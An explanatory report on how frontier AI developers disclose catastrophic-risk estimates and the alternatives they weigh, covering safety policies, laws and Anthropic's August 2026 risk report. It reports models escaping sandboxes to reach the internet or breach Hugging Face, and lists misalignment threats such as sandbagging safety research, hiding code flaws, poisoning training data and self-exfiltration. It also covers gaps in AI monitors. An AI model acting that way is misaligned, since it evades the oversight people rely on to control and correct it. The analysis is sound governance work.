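# What a Safety-Focused AI Developer Should Disclose About Its Risk Estimates and the Alternatives It Considered

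## The decisions a developer makes and what it already tells the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some of them believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but that they should help build it anyway, because a careful company at the frontier can make the technology safer than it would otherwise be. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that when Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq, it told investors of concerns, inside the company and among researchers and regulators, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

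People who never agreed to this bet would also be harmed if it fails, so it is fair to ask what explanation the company owes them. Any answer has to start with what the company decides and what it already publishes.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of the most severe harms from AI, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control, but companies set different thresholds for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for harms on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A company could truthfully call the risk low under one definition and not under the other, so an estimate is of little use without its definition.

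### To train, to use, to release, to stop

A developer first pretrains a model, which takes more computation than any later step. It then trains the model further, lets its own staff use it, and releases it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

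An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain its strongest models. Internal use also carries the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic already uses its model Claude to write code, run experiments and check the safety of the next Claude. Infobae reports that Anthropic told investors it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact, because its indicators of the pace lag behind events.

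A developer can also decide not to go ahead, and people use the word "pause" loosely for several different choices.

A *delay* postpones one training run or release for a limited time while other work continues. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It did so to better protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and to work on alignment (making the model act as people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

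In a *unilateral pause*, one developer stops training or releasing more capable models although its rivals have not agreed to stop. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network configuration flaw to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later described the halt as a choice that set it back competitively, made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

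In a *coordinated pause*, several developers stop under the same conditions, with some way to check that each has stopped. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed a version of this. They want companies to adopt common limits on capability and to prove that their safeguards suffice before a model exceeds one. Any company without that proof would have to wait at the limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

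Duration doesn't reliably show which of these a company has chosen. OpenAI paused a whole class of work for 11 days, while Anthropic delayed one run for at least six weeks.

### What there is to disclose

A developer facing these decisions could tell the public four things.

A developer could explain why it builds the technology at all and why it thinks a particular step is safe enough. The most disciplined form of this explanation is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

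The developer could give its *risk estimates*, which come in different kinds that people often confuse. Absolute risk is the chance that the developer's own systems cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk is the change in the whole world's risk that results from the developer's choice, given what others do. A company might have a high absolute risk but a marginal risk near zero, or even negative, if a more careless rival would have built the same thing a month later. A conditional risk estimate is the probability of catastrophe given a particular course of action or future, such as the company carrying on or governments agreeing on limits first.

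A developer could publish its plans for different scenarios, such as a rival pulling ahead, a safety technique failing, or a government offering to enforce a halt.

It could also publish a *comparison of possible actions*, setting the option it chose beside the ones it rejected. This differs from publishing its reasoning, because a company can argue at length that a release is safe without explaining why it did not wait three months or release to fewer people.

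### The documents that exist

The basic document is the safety policy, a developer's published rules for handling catastrophic risk. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such policies across developers by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

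Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, explains more of its reasoning than one expects from a rulebook. The company argues that if one developer paused while others moved on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For that reason, in February 2026 it dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. An appendix sets out three scenarios. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay development as needed to reach a matching standard. If one competitor adopts a better protection at modest cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. The scenarios do not include a race against close rivals with weak protections, which Anthropic calls likely enough to prepare for. In that case it promises extra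 analysis and board approval but does not commit to any particular action.

Besides the policy, Anthropic publishes system cards with new models, describing how it tested them. It also issues risk reports every three to six months, which gather the evidence on its current risks, its protections and their weaknesses. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) grade risk in words: "low", "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely".

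The safety roadmap lists goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal. In February 2026 the company committed to finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" in meeting it, and reported success in October. Outsiders can hold a company to a goal like that, but it is a plan for only one future, in which work proceeds roughly as expected.

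Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds a yearly account of the company's progress towards its charter. It ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has a say in who reviews the risk reports.

OpenAI's main policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. OpenAI also committed to publishing a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards with each launch. In August 2026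 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three classes of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The document describes how OpenAI makes these estimates but does not include them.

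The other three companies have published less of this kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds much like those of its rivals. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones (AISafety.info, *All the labs AI safety plans*, 2025). Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Meta stops development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework relies on test scores rather than probabilities of catastrophe, and METR found conditions in it for halting a release but none for halting development. All three companies have also released model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter.

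The table marks which of the four things each document contains. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 policies.

| Document | Reasoning | Risk estimates | Plans for different futures | Comparison of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety policy | Yes | No | Three scenarios about rivals | Pausing alone, in outline |
| Anthropic, risk reports | Yes | Graded in words | Next steps | Risks against benefits |
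| Anthropic, safety roadmap | In part | No | One path, with dates | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | In part | No | Clause on rivals' releases | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In part | Method only | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, safety policy | In part | No | May depend on rivals | No |
| Meta, safety policy | In part | No | Stop if risk stays critical | No |
| xAI, safety policy | In part | Test scores only | Conditions for halting a release | No |
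| System and model cards | Test evidence | Judgements on thresholds | No | No |

The right-hand column is nearly empty. Anthropic comes closest to filling it, but its comparison is a general one between stopping alone and carrying on, not one between the options it has for a given model in a given month.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including when the model is used internally. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Only the state receives summaries of the risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, the latter normally within 15 days. A developer that violates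 its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

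The European Union has an AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code covers risk in more depth than SB 53 does. It calls for signatories to estimate, at least qualitatively, the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and to explain to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI repeats this duty almost word for word in its governance framework. The public, unlike the AI Office, is entitled to at most a summary.

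Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a developer to give a single overall probability of catastrophe or to say which alternatives it considered. The developer must justify going ahead but need not explain why it chose that over a delay, a narrower release or a halt.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, that the company was the first to do this and that its compliance framework is weaker than its policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If the state fines a company for breaking its own published framework, every specific promise in that framework is a liability, so the company has an incentive to put its bolder promises in a document that the law may not cover.

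Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stricter law. Mathur reports that it would require developers to assess risks before they begin training or internal use, and would let regulators block either. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

### How the policies score

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored each of the twelve published safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the supporting passage,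 their reasons and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also considered a hypothetical company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median.

The researchers scored only whether commitments exist on paper, not their quality or what the companies actually do. They accept that scoring involves judgement, and that low marks may be natural in a field so much younger than the ones it is measured against. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind its 34%. Still, the 51% is hard to dismiss, since at least one company has already committed to each of those practices.

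A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17%, so copying peers would barely help there. Risk analysis and evaluation includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, which Stelling and colleagues want stated as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and several measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the whole industry.

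## The view that regular risk reports are the right disclosure

Risk analysis is the weakest part of the published policies, and one proposed remedy is a regular document devoted to it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that risk reports should be the centre of what a developer discloses. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, whereas a risk report presents the evidence for and against danger and need not include a verdict.

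### Evidence or argument

Redwood wants a report to cover whether the company kept its commitments on catastrophic risk, and how well they worked. It should describe incidents, including misaligned behaviour, security breaches and mistakes that would raise the risk later if uncorrected. It should include interviews with employees about the dangers and capabilities they expect, and list the risks that the company has too little evidence to rule out. Redwood would consider a report complete if it gave readers all the significant private information that would help them estimate current and near-term risk.

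The objection to safety cases is mainly that writing one biases the people who write it. A researcher whose task is to argue that a model is safe will look for support, and every piece of contrary evidence makes the task harder. Redwood also thinks the company very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed, so somebody would have to produce a document that makes it look successful. Redwood concedes that a company will feel pressure to play down concerns in a risk report too, but thinks it helps at least to ask the writers for the strongest arguments on both sides.

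Experts also disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is. Someone who rejects the company's assumptions will get little from an argument that starts from them, but can still use the evidence.

The most attractive feature of a risk report is that a company can complete one even if it concludes that the risk is too high or that it cannot rule out a catastrophe. Anthropic's old policy discouraged such admissions. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if, given rivals' models, it adds little to the world's total risk.

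The reply to this concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse, and the companies hold nearly all of it. They can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. When evidence is this sparse, the conclusion depends more on which question is asked than on the evidence. The company can't show that its system is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, but there is also no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Requiring compelling evidence of danger favors the companies that investigate least.

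Leading developers accept some of this reasoning when they talk about the industry as a whole. Altman and Brockman's proposed capability limits put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It says that for models that can automate AI research, the argument should also account for the possibility that the AI systems have tampered with the evidence. These are effectively safety cases, though Anthropic does not commit to meeting the standard unless others do.

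Williams and Freund also argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway.

Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs on the developer, but it expects that in practice an emphasis on safety cases would produce bad ones. It also doubts that the criticism "your safety case was poorly done" would ever move anyone to strong action. It still wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue for a high degree of safety, and it would allow a safety case inside a risk report, where others could criticise it.

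Who is right depends a lot on who judges the document. If a regulator can refuse permission when a safety case fails, the company can't avoid that outcome by writing a bad one. If the company judges its own case, Redwood's pessimism seems well founded, because the author and the examiner want the same result. Developers today mostly judge their own cases, which favours risk reports for now. That argument wouldn't apply under a law like the one Amodei has proposed.

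### When a report should come due

People who agree on what to disclose may still disagree about when. The obvious time is a model's release, since companies already run tests and publish system cards then.

Release is also when a company is in the greatest hurry. If it must finish a report before it can ship a model, it will finish on time even if the report suffers. Models can also be dangerous before release. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, and such a model could also be stolen or interfere with the training of its successor. A rule that applies only at release encourages people to treat models as safe until then. It might also give a company a reason to keep its best model for its own use.

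Reporting on a fixed schedule avoids the rush and can cover internal models, but the reports will often come out after the risk has already appeared. A company that reports every few months may start using a new model well before reporting on it, so readers have to judge that model by evidence about an older one. This is tolerable as long as progress is fairly smooth and the safeguards would also suffice for whatever the company might plausibly train in the next six months. If AI begins to speed up AI research a great deal, that safety margin disappears and the company has to report more often.

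Anthropic deliberately accepted older information in exchange for more thorough reports. Since July 2026, its risk reports have described its models and activities as of a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication. The company said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and that this would be easier if it didn't have to work in late developments at short notice. Because reports may be six months apart, a model that enters use the day after one coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months, unless Anthropic decides that it is risky enough to need its own analysis.

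Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal legislation would require a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which puts risk assessment first among five principles for a law, ahead of testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He notes that Anthropic had long supported such assessments for commercially released models. The law he now proposes would require them earlier, before training or internal use.

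Assessing risk before training begins would answer the complaint that reports come too late, and stopping would still be relatively easy at that point. But there would be no new model to test, so the assessment would have to be a forecast from earlier systems. Even a review just before internal use relies heavily on older models. Anthropic carried out such a review for an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the review was much shorter than a normal one and consisted mostly of discussions among the key people involved, and that in reviews of this kind most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic partly compensated by first using the model only where it had better controls.

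A developer can do a quick assessment before internal use to catch any obvious reason to wait, then examine what happened afterwards in a regularly scheduled report. Combining the two in one document would force the developer to rush the analysis again.

Redwood would also let companies start full reporting and review later, because it is expensive. It suggests waiting until AI substantially accelerates AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or until AI could reasonably fill some entry-level technical jobs. Meanwhile it wants companies to practise, as Anthropic has done. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report on misalignment risk from Anthropic's deployed models as practice for possible future obligations, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

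### What Anthropic has promised

Section 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the rules for its risk reports. Under section 3.1, a report covers every model the company has released, and any internal model that it determines could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model in an earlier report. At a minimum, these internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

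Anthropic must also publish some risk analyses outside the regular schedule. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when its staff start using the model.

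In section 3.2, the company promises to be candid, to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to share what it finds. If it describes a protection in a report, it must keep to that description or disclose noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report.

Section 3.3 lists what a risk report must contain. Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to examine, present its evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, and describe its protections and how well they work. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after those protections. It must also give an overall assessment, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and set out its plans for monitoring and reducing those risks.

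The company must also discuss noteworthy changes in its protections, any decisions since the last report to use riskier models internally, and any safety roadmap goals it changed or missed.

This last duty gives the roadmap some force. Anthropic will openly grade itself against the roadmap's public goals, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal is to keep a record of all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search it for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Another is "moonshot" research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. It hopes that publishing a goal will force parts of the company to cooperate on work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

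Williams and Freund value the roadmap because outsiders can see whether Anthropic reaches a concrete near-term goal, whereas the old policy named future standards without defining them. They also note an obvious weakness in that Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. They would have liked commitments to minimum staffing or investment for each goal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the whole policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

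Under section 3.4, Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

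Section 3.5 allows Anthropic to remove material for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

The most ambitious promise Anthropic makes about its risk reports is that they will reflect its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. Few companies volunteer to answer that question in public. To answer it honestly, Anthropic would have to name the benefits, identify who receives them, and explain why they outweigh a danger that falls on everyone.

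But Anthropic could pass this test without choosing the best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model now brings benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 60, while waiting three months brings benefits worth 95 and expected harm worth 30. The benefits exceed the harm either way, so Anthropic could truthfully say that releasing now was justified. Waiting would still be much better, with a net value of 65 instead of 40. Section 3.3 does not require the company to calculate the net value of waiting.

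In one case the policy requires a comparison, but with competitors rather than with the other things Anthropic could have done. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors. It must also describe the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

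### The report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. The company examined misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, with separate ratings for novel and non-novel ones. Two of the four ratings rose, but neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

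Cyberattacks are not among the core threats. Mowshowitz rightly finds this odd. In its proposal for legislation, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among four risks whose harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The threat is that an AI system deliberately does something that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might hold back effort on safety research, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of future models, or copy itself out of the company's control.

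The analysis divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total risk is the sum, over the three kinds, of:

probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in this formula with words instead of numbers. It says severe, broad misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 60% gets a 0.4% chance that such misalignment exists and defeats the safeguards. A reader who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets 2.25%, more than five times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and Mowshowitz could not find a strict definition separating "very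 low", "low" and "medium".

The evidence includes experience with earlier models, tests of alignment, and experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models in adverse ways. Anthropic also relies on its belief that its models are bad at hiding what they are doing. AI monitors scan records of internal use, and human researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week. But one monitor covers only a quarter of the traffic in which a model might take an impactful action, and a filter meant to remove false alarms discarded most of the real ones in two of the tests.

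Anthropic admits that its models may be better at concealment than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also admits that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These admissions are serious, since much of the argument would fail if the models were better at concealment than Anthropic believes.

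Mowshowitz accepts many of the claims but came away slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He doubts that safeguards would stop undetected broad misalignment. He also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He objects that the analysis excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work, since most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach looked to him like incidental harm. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

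This part of the report is structured as a safety case, with eight main claims leading to the conclusion that the risk is low. It gives some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. It argues towards reassurance, as Redwood feared, but it also sets out its steps, so a critic could say exactly which ones he rejected.

The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best tests no longer distinguish well between models. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly caused the pace of progress to double. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

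One piece of evidence is CoBench, a test in which models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company also says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company merges and makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it has no internal consensus on how likely the worst outcomes are.

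A change to the threshold in July makes this rating harder to interpret. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company argues that the pace may well stay steady in such a case. But the slowing factors could fade, and readers of the rating would then have had little warning.

The most alarming disclosure is that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that about 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for employees had switched off both the filters and the logging.

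Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic concluded that other, unknown problems were now more likely, and it retroactively raised its February rating for non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low". The rating for novel weapons did not rise, but the company had narrowed that threshold in May from models that significantly help an attacker to models that can stand in for scarce human experts.

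This episode shows that a risk report, whatever its format, cannot disclose a fault the company has not found. In February, while the filters were off, Anthropic published a report that did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. But because it had to report regularly, the company had to return to the subject six months later and correct itself in public. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, now thinks they reveal a good deal of alarming information that Anthropic was free to withhold.

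Readers still depend on the company's choice of what to include. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. Its review described the report as mostly candid, but criticized it for making one section more reassuring than the full record justified and for omitting the most informative incident. According to iXBT, Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

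An omission like this is harder to detect than a redaction, because outsiders can see that something was redacted but can't count the incidents a company leaves out. In the February report, for example, Anthropic listed an entire appendix as redacted, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that its reviewers could read but the public could not.

### How far the weighing of benefits goes

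The August report has a section that Mowshowitz lists as covering the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. This is a reasonable subject that bears on whether Anthropic should exist in its present form, but it is too broad to settle what the company should do with a particular model.

The clearest example is Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Anthropic is not slowing development broadly. It could instead have released the model, restricted it to a few safety projects, or shelved it. Mowshowitz read the report and still had to guess why Anthropic chose this course. He suggests that the model may be too specialised for customers, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster.

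The public would learn something different about the risk from each of these reasons. Keeping a model inside the company is not obviously the cautious option. In its analysis of misalignment, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. By that reasoning, not releasing Model 2 left most of the misalignment risk in place. So readers would most want a comparison between using the model internally and not using it at all.

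## The view that a developer should publish its probabilities, its plans and the options it rejected

Mowshowitz had to guess why Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own use, because no rule requires the company to explain why it chooses one option over another. Some people want such a rule, or at least a strong custom. They believe a company that exposes everyone to a danger should tell them how large it thinks the danger is, why it builds the technology anyway, and what would make it stop.

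### The argument from imposed risk

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon wrote on 8 September 2026 that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

The moral argument is that an AI developer takes risks with other people's lives. When someone gambles with other people's money rather than her own, they can fairly ask what the odds are and why she finds them acceptable, especially if she never asked for the money. An AI developer can't ask everyone on Earth for consent. Publishing its reasoning is a poor substitute, but it lets the people at risk object and helps governments decide whether to step in.

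A frontier AI developer has more reason to publish a probability than people who impose everyday risks on others, such as drivers. Insurers and governments know the risks of driving from long records, and drivers follow rules that other people wrote. With a frontier model, people disagree about the size of the risk by orders of magnitude, and the company that profits from the model holds most of the evidence. The argument for publishing gets weaker as the risk gets smaller, so a company that thinks its risk is tiny has a good reason to say so.

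A company could meet the simplest version of this demand in half a page. It would write that it is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, and that this could cause human extinction. It would describe the circumstances that make building AGI the lesser evil, for example that less careful companies would otherwise build it first. It would promise to stop if those circumstances changed, and specify what outsiders could observe to tell whether they had. An optimistic company could also meet this demand, and its critics would then know exactly what they disagreed with.

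The promise to stop matters most. Without it, "we have to build this because others will" is an excuse that never expires.

Some developers do not see themselves as reluctant. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the upside of AGI was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It also gave a factual reason for moving early. Many people at the company thought the world would be safest if AGI arrived soon but then improved slowly, because they expected easier coordination and less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that could make progress jump. Outsiders can check parts of that reasoning over time, but OpenAI did not explain what would make it decide to stop.

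Critics also want companies to separate their public-spirited motives from their private ones. They point out that the benefits of AGI will still be available in twenty years, so hurrying mainly serves people who might not live that long, including executives. This seems a little unfair, because today's patients might not live that long either. Amodei writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself. Nobody could neatly divide that motive into selfish and altruistic parts. A company could still estimate how many people a year's delay would harm, which is more useful to know than how pure its founders' motives are.

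*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* gives a specific, checkable reason for building AI. Its author fears catastrophe from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but doubts that the existing arguments are strong enough to win a worldwide halt. He wants better evidence about how training shapes behaviour. For example, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, most leading models answer "octopus" almost every time. He would rerun parts of the training with small changes to find the source of this answer, then use the same method to study more worrying behaviour, such as lying or resisting shutdown.

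Perhaps only a company that can train frontier models can do this research. But the author weakly guesses that models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could teach us most of what we want to learn. That would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, probably not billions. A developer that offers this reason should explain why it needs the newest models, and should drop the reason if older ones turn out to be enough.

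### What the heads of developers have said

Several heads of frontier developers have talked about the odds in interviews, though rarely about the odds of the same event.

In October 2023 Amodei said on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 percent. His estimate combined failures of the models, misuse by people, organisations or nations, and conflicts that AI might provoke between them. Others have since repeated the remark as a 25% chance that the technology could end human civilisation, which drops the lower end of his range and turns a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation into the end of it. In September 2025, at an Axios event in Washington, Amodei gave a single figure of 25%, but for the vaguer outcome that things go "really, really badly".

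Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was clearer about which event he was estimating. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 percent. He thought the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a figure for the risk because he thought a number would imply a precision that nobody has. He did call the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

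Altman has described the worst case without attaching a probability to it. In a January 2023 interview, he called it "lights out for all of us". In September 2026, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, he said that even a 10% risk of a disastrous outcome was unacceptable. That figure is a limit on the risk he would accept, not an estimate of the risk. If he meant the same kind of disaster as his rivals Amodei and Musk, both of them have publicly put the danger at or above his limit.

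All of these figures describe the danger to the world from everyone's AI, and a listener can learn from them roughly how worried the speaker is. None of them estimates the absolute risk from the speaker's own company or how that company's next decision would change the total.

One proposal is for each company to publish a page that gives a separate probability for each of four outcomes: AI kills more than a billion people, an AI from that company does so within five years, AI helps terrorists kill on that scale, and AI systems take over a large part of the world mostly on their own. The company would link to this page whenever it used the word "catastrophe" elsewhere. The page would also say that views inside the company vary, so that readers didn't mistake the leadership's estimates for everyone's.

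### Whether a number would help

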